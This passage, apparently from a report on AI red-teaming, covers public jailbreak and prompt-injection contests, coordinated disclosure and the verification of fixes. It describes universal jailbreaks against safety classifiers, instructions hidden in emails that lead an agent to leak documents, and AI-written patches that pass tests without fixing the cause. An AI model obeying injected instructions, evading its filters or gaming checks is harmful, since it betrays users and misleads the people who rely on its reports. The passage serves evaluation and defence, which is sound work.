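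GAO's table already records that the platforms resisted, so none of the four companies can answer this finding by citing how many dangerous requests its model refuses. The companies can reasonably answer that the tests covered the versions available in the spring, and all four told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards.

It is less clear how much the platforms added to the investigators' abilities. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim of uplift may well be true, but GAO's summary describes no group that tried to produce the same plans without AI. GAO also warns that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. A follow-up could give the same planning task to two groups of people with no experience of bypassing safeguards, one with a chatbot and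 one with only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

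## Prize contests to break a system

Long before chatbots, companies offered prizes to anyone who could break their products. If nobody won, the company announced that the product was secure. "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests" (Schneier, 1998), published in the monthly security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, argued that such contests seldom produce useful data.

### Schneier's objections

Schneier first complains that the rules are usually unfair. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count any weakness as a result, even if an attack using it would be too slow to be practical. A contest typically gives entrants much less information and only one way to win. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted message and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original text. Nobody won, yet cryptographers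 have since broken FEAL repeatedly, using several methods.

Nobody controls how contestants analyze the system, either. If ten people each spend 100 hours, they may all try the same things, and some of them may not be competent. An unclaimed prize is therefore hard to interpret even with a count of the hours, because a hundred similar attempts can amount to a single trial.

The prize is also too small. In 1998, Schneier conservatively put a competent analyst's rate at $125 an hour, so $10,000 paid for two weeks of work, which was not enough time even to dig through the code. A larger prize helps less than it seems to, because an entrant may find nothing or lose to someone faster. Good analysts do better by taking paid work or studying a system they can publish a paper about.

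Schneier was running a contest too, with $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, a cipher he had helped design. The design was public, and entrants could submit any kind of weakness. He also approved of the RSA challenges, which offered prizes for factoring large numbers, because researchers already wanted to work on that problem. So a contest can reward useful research. Schneier objects to judging a system's security by an unclaimed prize rather than by how much skilled analysis the system has received.

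### The Swiss Post trial of 2019

A Swiss test of internet voting is a good check on this argument, because entrants attacked a running system while other people could read its source code. Swiss Post, the national postal service, planned to offer a new system built by the Spanish company Scytl to up to 100 percent of voters in the cantons that wanted it. Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish the code first. The federal government and the cantons also required a public intrusion test, open to anyone in the world.

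The test ran from February 25 to March 24, 2019. Swiss Post offered between 100 and 50,000 francs for each useful finding, up to a total of 150,000. The target had the same setup as the planned voting system, except that Swiss Post turned off a defense that blocks suspicious internet addresses, to avoid hindering the entrants.

After the contest, Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) announced that around 3,200 international IT experts had attacked the system. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (Bundeskanzlei, 2019), counts 3,186 registrations, but only 1,090 people or teams logged in, 822 people collected the voting cards needed to cast a test vote, and 80 submitted reports. The Chancellery also assumed that some participants were interested citizens rather than experts. Some of those who reported nothing may have worked hard,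 so 80 may be too low a count of serious attackers, but 3,200 is certainly too high.

Those 80 people sent in 173 reports. The organizers confirmed 16, all of them minor departures from good security practice, and Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in total. Nobody broke into the system, changed a vote or found out how someone had voted.

The rules of Swiss Post's 2019 e-voting test barred entrants from attacking the cantons, the companies that printed the voting cards or Swiss Post's other services, and from trying to overload the servers. Swiss Post paid nothing for attacks on voters' own computers or for tricking people with fake messages. The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains that a public test cannot realistically simulate the mistakes people make, and that there are better ways to control some of these risks. These reasons are sensible, but a real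 attacker could use any of the excluded routes. The Chancellery also stated that the test was not meant to prove that e-voting could not be hacked.

### What researchers found by reading the code

Swiss Post released the source code on February 7. Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society in Canada, Olivier Pereira of UCLouvain and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne studied it without entering the contest. On March 12, while the contest was still running, they published the first of three papers on serious flaws. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, is the later technical account.

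The voting system was supposed to reveal cheating even if an attacker controlled most of its servers. Before decryption, several servers shuffled the votes in turn so that nobody could connect a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace votes during the shuffle, so each server had to prove mathematically that its output contained the same votes as its input, without revealing how it had reordered them.

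Those proofs depended on a set of starting numbers, and the system gave auditors no way to check how the numbers had been chosen. A dishonest server that knew a hidden relationship between the numbers could change votes and forge a proof that passed the check.

Another flaw affected the proofs meant to show that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly. In such a proof, a server must commit to certain values before it learns what question it has to answer. The software calculates the question from those values, and the calculation must also include the whole claim being proved. Swiss Post's system left part of the claim out, so a dishonest server could learn the question first and then adjust the claim to fit. It could replace valid votes with nonsense and still pass the check.

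The same mistake undermined the voters' own check. Each voter received a sheet by mail with a secret code for every option, and after voting saw the code for the choice the system had recorded. Malicious software on the voter's computer could submit a meaningless vote and still get the right code back. The voter would think everything had worked, but the vote would be invalid. The older system, which four cantons were already using, had the same flaw.

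An attacker needed control of a server or a voter's computer to exploit these flaws. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation of the older system, because it would have produced invalid votes that officials would have noticed when they decrypted the ballot box. The flaw in the shuffle was worse, since someone controlling a server could replace votes with other valid ones.

After the first paper, the Federal Chancellery declared in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* that the new system did not meet the legal requirements, and it began to review its own certification procedure. When the researchers showed that a flaw also affected the older system, Swiss Post withdrew that system from the votes of May 19. The Chancellery then commissioned three independent expert reports on it. In June the Swiss government postponed its plan to make e-voting a regular option, and for a time the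 country offered no e-voting, according to SwissCommunity. The Australian state of New South Wales, which used related software, installed an emergency patch during an election.

### Whether the contest or the open code did the work

The Bundeskanzlei concluded that the most valuable reports were about the source code. These didn't count as contest entries because the researchers had not demonstrated the flaws by attacking the running system. Most entrants also attacked from outside, while the proofs were mainly meant to catch a dishonest insider, so someone could have spent all four weeks trying to break in without testing whether the proofs worked.

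Swiss Post nevertheless told PortSwigger (*Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*) that finding such flaws was "the very point of the public intrusion test". That is hard to accept because the people who found them had refused to take part. Lewis called the test a foolish publicity stunt. The Chancellery argues more modestly that press coverage of the contest probably led more people to examine the code. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the coverage brought in these particular researchers.

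Publishing the code was not enough by itself either. Swiss Post's terms of access barred anyone from publishing a flaw until 45 days after the last communication with the owners about it, so each new message could extend the wait. The researchers considered it unethical to agree to this and worked from a leaked copy. Haines and colleagues credit the Swiss rule that required a public review and entitled anyone to examine the code and publish studies of it. Earlier audits had missed the flaws, so they were probably found this time because skilled people with an interest in the subject could read the code and were free to talk about it.

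Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* reports that Swiss Post later paid a bounty for the flaws, and that Lewis's organization received 2,500 francs of it, more than all the contest entrants received together.

Swiss Post has since improved its approach. According to Swiss Post (2026), the security-related parts of the code have been public since 2021, and rewards go up to 230,000 euros. In the July 2026 test, Swiss Post deactivated some network defenses so that 20 selected testers could examine the system in greater depth. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports 85 submissions, six confirmed findings and about 38,000 francs in rewards. The most serious flaw might have disrupted access to the voting server but did not put the votes at risk.

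In September, ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique* (2026) reported that the Swiss government had authorized Neuchâtel to use Swiss Post's e-voting system in new trials, which the canton planned to start with the November vote. "Hacker test passed" is the kind of headline Schneier objected to. The system's code has been open for five years, which is better evidence for it than the 5,479 internet addresses Swiss Post counted during the three-week hacker test.

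### Anthropic's 2025 challenge

Attacking a chatbot takes less preparation than reverse-engineering a voting system, so a small prize can attract more testing. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by new filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's replies for forbidden content. Entrants had to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight.

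Nobody won the prize in an earlier private contest. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak for the contest's ten questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The public challenge tested an improved version that Anthropic thought could be practical to use.

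This version held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. In total, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Anthropic offered no money at first. Two days in, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It later decided to reward the other two successful entrants too, bringing the total to $55,000. That averages about $15 per hour of work, far below what Schneier thought a competent analyst should cost in 1998. The other 335 participants received nothing. Some capable people evidently entered for other reasons, such as curiosity or reputation. Schneier underestimated these motives, at least for a task that someone can attempt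 in an evening.

Willison (2025) criticized the private contest for its focus on a single universal jailbreak, since a method that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The public results support this criticism. Anthropic's chart shows that all 339 participants passed the first of the eight questions, and only four passed the last. The early questions may have been easier or less dangerous, but a jailbreak that works on one question is enough for a criminal who needs only that answer. Anthropic appears to have counted only people who passed the first question, so more people may have tried.

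The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses it noticed. Anthropic estimated that the grader's errors affected only 0.26 percent of submissions.

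Anthropic wrote that it would use the contest's findings in future versions of the filters, but named no specific repair. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which helped to run the challenge, credits the entrants with helping to strengthen Claude's protections but doesn't name a repair either. The contest clearly did mean that Anthropic could no longer suggest that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and the company published this result within three days of the end.

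### The Gray Swan competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a much larger contest on its Arena, a website where people compete to make AI models break their rules. The targets were agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, in 44 simulated situations. In one, the agent played a medical clerk who had to keep patients' records private. Participants did not know which of 22 models they were attacking.

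The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the contest and ruled on disputed entries, and its American counterpart helped with the judging. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, the British institute and several universities, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants broke every model on every type of behavior tested.

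About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 1.47 percent for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49 percent for one of Meta's Llama models (Gray Swan, 2025). These rates understate how vulnerable the models were to skilled attackers who kept trying. An entrant could score once for each combination of model and behavior, for a maximum of 968 successes, and the top five entrants each finished with 924.

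The researchers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), with 4,700 attacks covering all 44 situations. They tried it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts per behavior. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, and attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on the others too. The researchers plan to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private and update it from later contests. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test and for outsiders to check it.

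The companies that co-sponsored the contest received all the attacks, so they could test their next models against them. This is more directly useful than what companies got from many earlier exercises, but neither the paper nor Gray Swan's summary identifies a safeguard that a company changed as a result.

A follow-up contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks by 464 people on 13 models. That is 3 percent of the 271,588 chats but 13 percent of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted, and either figure could appear in a headline. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),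 reports that every model again failed at least once, but some failed much more often than others.

The $300,000 contest that Gray Swan launched in October 2026 is also about indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and Gray Swan scheduled new scenarios each week until November 2, Kahn reported. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest as the most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, because participants attack models inside the kind of software that companies deploy. The same passage presents Reflection's sponsorship as support for safety and notes that its Beam model "is participating". Taking part shows some willingness to be tested, but it isn't evidence that Beam did well.

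### The organizers' case for contests

Gray Swan argues that large public contests provide information "that internal testing alone often misses". In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan adds that a good score on existing benchmarks can create a false sense of security. CAISI, which has less commercial interest in such contests, similarly argues that they are closer to what a deployed system will face, because real attackers adapt to the defenses they meet and a fixed set of test questions does not.

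Anthropic's challenge is some of the best evidence for this. Before it began, the company tested the improved filters on 10,000 attacks it had generated automatically. 86 percent of the attacks worked without the filters and only 4.4 percent with them. The results showed reasonably well how the filters handled known kinds of attack, but not whether a determined person could get past them on every question, which the public found out within a week.

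This supports testing by motivated outsiders more than prize contests specifically. A hired team with the same skills might have found the same jailbreak, perhaps sooner. None of these organizers has published a comparison of what a contest found with what the developer already knew, so the claim that contests find flaws internal teams miss is plausible but largely unmeasured. A developer could measure it by giving an outside body a sealed list of known flaws before the contest, to be compared with what the contestants find.

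The advantage may also be shrinking. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacks on agents now need more technical knowledge. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. The company now offers training and beginners' challenges to maintain the supply of participants.

### What to ask about a contest

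A useful first step is to check the rules for anything a real attacker could do that an entrant could not. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required people to write every attack by hand, which made the competition fairer but excluded the automated attacks that a criminal might use. In the follow-up contest, the researchers turned off most models' extended reasoning to compare them with models that lack it. A company that sells one of those models with reasoning turned on should be careful about citing the results as evidence that the model is either secure or vulnerable.

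The prize should be large enough for the skill the attack requires. A few thousand dollars may attract many people who can persuade a chatbot to misbehave, but is unlikely to attract someone who must first spend a month learning how a system works. In the 2025 contest, 161 people shared $171,800, and the largest total among the top ten was about $9,300. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the British institute, which some of them may have valued more than the money. What a contest pays for also matters, as the DEF CON judges found in 2024 when they began paying more for evidence than for single jailbreaks. If nobody wins, the organizer should report how many experienced people made a serious attempt and for how long, rather than how many registered.

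A judge should also find out who gets the findings and what they may do with them. In the 2025 contest, sponsors received all the attacks, while participants had to keep theirs private until 30 days after the contest ended and risked disqualification if they tried to identify a model. A 30-day wait is short by the standards of computer security. Some models stayed anonymous for longer, and seven of the 22 were still unnamed when Gray Swan published its results, at the request of the companies that made them. Gray Swan named no model from Google or Amazon, although both companies had models in the contest and Google DeepMind was one of the sponsors. The later paper does name several Gemini models in its benchmark results.

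Gray Swan also sells services to the companies whose models it tests. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and runs private contests for AI developers under nondisclosure agreements. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises the Arena as a way to find "the vulnerabilities your internal team can't". Gray Swan's *Latest News* announces a commercial product that helps businesses block indirect prompt injection, the weakness the company's October contest publicized.

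These interests could bias a contest in opposite directions. Alarming results help sell protection, but results that embarrass a particular client could cost Gray Swan a contract. As precautions in 2025, Gray Swan had government experts calibrate the automated judges and decide the appeals, and it promised not to train its own defenses on the attacks. Nothing in its published results suggests that it altered a score. But government experts can protect only the scoring, and a contest's organizer and sponsors also choose the targets, the rules and the names that appear in the results. Someone with no contract with the companies would be better placed to make those choices, or at least approve them before the contest opens.

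## Following a reported flaw to a verified fix

The companies that sponsored Gray Swan's 2025 contest received all the successful attacks and may have used them to strengthen several safeguards. An outsider can find out whether they did only by following individual findings from the report to the repair.

Remediation is any change a developer makes in response to a finding, whether to the model, its filters, the surrounding product or the documentation. A verified fix is a remediation that someone other than the developer has retested and found to work.

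In a study for the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh and colleagues found that hired testers usually can't say which of their findings led to a verified fix. The study's 26 interviews can't show how often developers fixed what testers found, because testers can't tell whether a developer quietly fixed a flaw or ignored it.

### The stages between a report and a lasting repair

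| Stage | Record it should leave | How a finding gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Received | A dated receipt with a reference number | The tester posts it on social media or sends it to the wrong address |
| Reproduced | The exact version and settings, with the number of attempts and failures | Staff try it too few times, or have already updated the model |
| Judged important | A severity rating with reasons | Staff treat it as a known problem or as outside the product's purpose |
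| Assigned | A named person or team, with a due date | The model, filter and product teams each expect another team to act |
| Changed | A description of the change and the version that contains it | A product launch takes priority, or the repair has too many side effects |
| Retested by an outsider | Counts of attempts and failures before and after the change | The tester's contract or access has ended |
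| Checked in the next version | Results of the same test on the new release | A new model replaces the repaired one and nobody reruns the test |

Suppose one of the eight people testing the email assistant finds a message that makes it send out a private document in 12 of 100 attempts. An engineer at the company tries the message five times. Because the assistant's replies are partly random, there is a 53 percent chance (0.88^5) that the engineer never sees the flaw, and the engineer may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The engineer would need 24 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. If the tester includes in the report how often the flaw appeared, the engineer can work out how many attempts to make.

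Developers should reject some reports, so a finding that doesn't lead to a fix isn't always a sign of neglect. A tester can dispute a rejection that comes with a written reason, but can do little if the developer never replies.

Some findings aren't clearly anyone's job to fix. Singh and colleagues point out that red teaming in other fields often reveals gaps in an organization. If a tester notices that nobody at the company reads customers' complaints about the assistant, an engineer can't fix that by adjusting a filter. The company may never assign the finding to anyone if it set up its queue of reports to handle bad prompts.

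### Coordinated disclosure for AI flaws

In computer security, the early stages follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the developer first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. The delay gives the developer time to fix the flaw, and the publication date gives it a reason to hurry. If no law or earlier promise obliges a company to act, that date may be the only pressure on it.

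In 2024 Sven Cattell, who helped run both DEF CON events, and colleagues proposed extending this routine from security vulnerabilities to AI flaws in general. A security vulnerability normally gives an attacker something, such as access to another person's files. Many AI flaws involve no attacker, as when a chatbot invents a law for someone who wants legal help, so a security team might reasonably say that handling them isn't its job. Disclosing such flaws therefore requires a standard for how the model should behave and someone to settle disputes about it. The 2024 DEF CON event tried both, using OLMo's model card as the standard.

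In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also define a flaw broadly, as any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including several leading developers.

Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for a particular flaw. The reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports. Developers said that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the other details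 to an open text box.

Flaws that affect several companies are harder to resolve. Gray Swan found that attacks on one model often work on others, but a company that receives a report doesn't normally pass it on. The finder has to fill in a different form for each developer, and may reasonably give up before reporting the flaw to all of them.

One proposed solution is FLARE-AI, a single open-source form with six required fields. The first few answers determine which questions appear next. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked with the researchers on the form, so they are more likely to accept the reports.

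Testers wanted a short form and the people receiving reports wanted detail, so the design has to balance the two. A structured form can also lose information. Singh and colleagues describe how the flagging buttons on social media reduced users' concerns to a few set categories, such as harassment or hate speech, and lost much of what the users meant. FLARE-AI should help more findings reach the right people in a usable state, but a company can receive a perfect report and still do nothing. If reporting becomes easier and repair doesn't, the backlog of unresolved reports will grow.

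### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

A programmer who learns that a program crashes on long file names can usually find and rewrite the faulty lines, leaving the rest of the program as it was. A language model has no such lines to rewrite, because training adjusts billions of numbers together, and the same numbers produce both good and bad answers. Singh and colleagues add that developers can't fully know what is in the training data, so they often can't trace a bad answer to its source.

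A developer can train the model further on examples of better behavior, but this may also change other behavior. For example, if a company trains its email assistant to distrust instructions inside messages, the assistant may refuse when a customer asks it to carry out a request in a colleague's message. The company might not notice for weeks, because nobody is testing for that.

A filter leaves the model unchanged, but it may block only the reported wording. It can also block too many harmless requests, as the prototype of Anthropic's classifiers did.

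Sometimes the best repair is a change to the product around the model. The email assistant could ask the customer for approval before it sends a document to a new address. Hidden instructions would fool the model as often as before, but the assistant would not send the document unless the customer approved.

An outsider retesting a repair should therefore try more than the original message. Suppose that message worked 12 percent of the time before the company added a filter, and now works in none of 100 attempts. The tester then writes 20 new versions and tries each five times, and 11 of these 100 attempts work. The filter has blocked the reported wording but left the flaw almost unchanged. The tester should also run a few hundred ordinary emails through the assistant to see whether it now refuses legitimate requests.

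Nobody can try every possible rewording. As one practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "You can't make a judgment on an infinite amount of things," so developers have to group behaviors into types. Anyone who claims that a flaw is fixed should say which type of request the retest covered.

### What each kind of remediation is worth

Changing the documentation is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't change the model's behavior, so it helps only if the people who read the document can act on it. A business deciding whether to use a model for legal research can act on a warning that the model invents laws, but a warning that the email assistant obeys hidden instructions would mostly help criminals.

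Blocking the reported wording takes a few hours and stops people from copying a published attack. This is worth doing while the developer works on a better fix, but it shouldn't count as the final one. A filter trained on many variations of the attack is considerably more useful, provided that a tester has tried new variations on it.

Developers can also change the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. This is quick, but the model may not follow them. At DEF CON in 2024, judges saw that OLMo sometimes ignored an added instruction to refuse. Further training can cover cases that no filter anticipated, and it still works when someone runs the model without the filter. But it takes longer, has the side effects described above, and may need repeating for the next model.

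A change to the product can limit the damage no matter what the attacker writes, so it is often the best remedy for an AI agent. The approval step slows customers down a little, and some will approve everything without reading it. A stricter version would prevent the assistant from sending any documents outside the company. For dangerous knowledge, the equivalent is to restrict access, for example by giving certain biological answers only to verified researchers.

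Withdrawing a feature or a model is the surest remedy and usually the most disruptive, because everyone who used it properly loses it too. It works only while the developer controls the system. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take those copies back.

A developer may use several kinds of fix over time, first blocking the known message, then adding an approval step and later retraining the model. The developer could say "we addressed all the findings" after making these changes, or after only adding text to a model card, so it helps to ask how many findings led to each kind of change.

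### The AI Cyber Challenge

Open-source software is a useful comparison because outsiders can count the repairs. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

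A patch earned up to six points, compared with two for proving that a flaw existed. Inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score. Most AI red-teaming contests pay only for breaking the system, so entrants have no reason to think about how to fix it.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written partly by competitors and organizers, counts 25 and reports that the systems patched 12. At the time of the final in August 2025, DARPA counted 18 flaws and 11 patches. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27 flaws. None of these sources explains the differences, which may come from later checking.

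After the final, engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 before anyone contacted the people who maintain each program. The organizers kept the details private until the maintainers released a fix or a standard 90-day window ended.

Even these well-checked findings didn't all lead to fixes. Maintainers had already repaired some before the engineers reproduced them. Others fell outside a project's threat model. For example, the developers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when processing a file, so they don't treat such an error as a security flaw. Another automated tool had already found one of the flaws, and the project had left it unfixed. Woeste doesn't say how many fixes maintainers accepted. The 12 patches for 25 flaws therefore show the share that AI systems tried to repair, which may differ from the share now fixed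 in the software people use.

The competition also produced good evidence for retesting. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding tools write patches for the planted flaws and ran three automatic checks. The program had to build, the original attack had to stop working, and the program's own tests had to pass. Experts then read the patches that passed all three checks and judged 20 of 53 (38 percent) from one tool and 26 of 57 (46 percent) from the other to be wrong.

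Some of these patches treated the symptom. When a program could loop forever, for example, a tool would cap the number of repetitions instead of correcting the mistake that caused the loop. Other patches stopped the attack but broke something else. One made an image program produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

Extra checks seem to help. The two highest-scoring teams in the competition tested their patches against several attacks, but about 16 and 21 percent of their patches were still wrong. Another team attacked each patched program for five minutes before submitting, and all of its patches were correct, although it may have been especially selective or had easier flaws.

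Zhang and colleagues used a model from early 2025, and current models may do better. But Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found similar problems in 2026 with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models often blocked only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The study used six complex flaws, so it was a hard test.

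If an AI developer retries the reported prompt, gets a refusal and closes the case, it has done less checking than the automatic tests that accepted those wrong patches.

### Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs with its models, reports flaws to the maintainers, and keeps a public ledger of these findings.

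Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the ledger shows only a date and a hash of the finding, a string of characters computed from its details. Anthropic then adds the flaw's status and severity ratings, but doesn't name the program or the type of flaw until the confidentiality period ends. Nobody can work out the details from the hash. Any change to the details would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic publishes them, outsiders can check that they match the original record, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Organizers of an AI safety test could do the same with findings that are too dangerous to publish immediately, so that none could be dropped without anyone noticing.

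The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November 2026. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of the 5,083 flaws were therefore marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the project's numbers damning.

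On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date. To its knowledge, maintainers had released patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, notes that only 217 of the 629 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain VulnCheck's tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

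The two shares have moved in opposite directions. The dashboard's share doubled between May and November. In May, it listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, about 6 percent, according to a snapshot preserved by Openwall (2026). The ledger's share fell by half between September and November. In September, it had 202 fixes, a share of about 9 percent, based on counts by VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The number of fixes rose slightly after that, but the number of reported flaws more than doubled, and new reports nearly always start out unfixed.

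Delay therefore explains much of the 4 percent, but probably not all of it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* notes that finders usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days, and more than half of the reported flaws in the November count were added after the September review. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those early reports still had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these unpatched reports may have been duplicates, which Anthropic has since stopped counting.

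Anthropic also depends on other people to make the repairs, and many of them are volunteers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that low-quality AI-generated submissions were hitting the most popular projects, and that smaller teams feared they would be next. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November, Stenberg had analyzed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. A report of something that isn't a flaw should never lead to a fix, so it lowers the share of reports that get fixed even if everyone is conscientious.

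Anthropic bears some responsibility for the quality of the reports it sends. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that its staff and partners had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws had gone to maintainers without review by an outside security firm, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Garrity found that, among the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3 percent there. Maintainers who trust Claude's ratings may spend their time on the wrong flaws.

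Smaller efforts have had better results. One finalist team from the AI Cyber Challenge later found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Sixty-two flaws are much easier to check and explain than 5,000, and maintainers had patched 36 of them by the time Woeste wrote.

The 4 percent therefore depends more on how fast AI can find flaws compared with how fast volunteers can deal with them than on whether Anthropic is sincere about getting flaws fixed. Better evidence of sincerity would be how carefully the company checks its reports, whether it offers working patches and how it responds when a maintainer disagrees.

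A company that receives findings about its own AI model has less excuse for slow fixes, because it employs the people who can make them and decides how many to assign. If it had fixed only 4 percent of the confirmed flaws six months after a public test, it would need to explain why.

### Four measures to request

A judge can learn a lot from four numbers if the developer calculates them for a fixed group of reports. Otherwise, a rush of new reports can make a diligent developer look worse, as happened with the ledger. Suppose a chatbot developer received 200 reports from a public test in January, and someone asks about them in July.

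- **Share reproduced.** The developer reproduced 120 of the 200 flaws, or 60 percent. A low share may mean that the reports were poor or that the developer didn't try very hard. An outsider can find out which by testing 20 of the rejected reports.
- **Share fixed.** Outsiders have verified fixes for 54 of the 120 reproduced flaws, or 45 percent. The developer should list changes that affected only the documentation separately.
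- **Median time to fix.** This is how long it took until half of the reproduced flaws had a verified fix. Here there is no median yet, because 54 is less than half of 120. A developer that used only the 54 repaired flaws might announce a median of nine days while 66 others had been open for six months.
- **Share still fixed after the next release.** When the developer releases its next model, the testers repeat their retests, and 45 of the 54 fixes still work, or 83 percent. A developer that never reruns the old tests can't supply this number.

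A developer could improve its numbers by fixing the easy flaws first or by dismissing the hard ones as unimportant. The judge should therefore ask for the same figures for the most serious flaws alone, and ask why any serious flaw remains open. If an event produced only ten confirmed flaws, percentages are of little use, and it is better to ask what happened to each one.

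## Publishing the findings, the data and the follow-up

Nobody can work out what share of the flaws a developer fixed unless they have a list of them. In October 2024, testers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave and wrote a report about them. NIST, the US standards agency behind the exercise, never published the report.

### The report that NIST withheld

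The conference was CAMLIS, the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) had announced the exercise that August as a joint project of NIST and Humane Intelligence in which companies could offer their workplace software as a target. The organizers invited the 30 top scorers from NIST's online round to Arlington.

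Kennedy and colleagues report that the testers there split into two teams to attack products submitted by four companies. They tried to make each product misbehave in six categories of risk, and also judged NIST's guidance on generative AI. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists the products as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence. It also reports that there were about 40 testers and that company representatives attended.

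This design was better than most because the organizers chose testers who had already shown some skill, and people from the companies could see the attacks.

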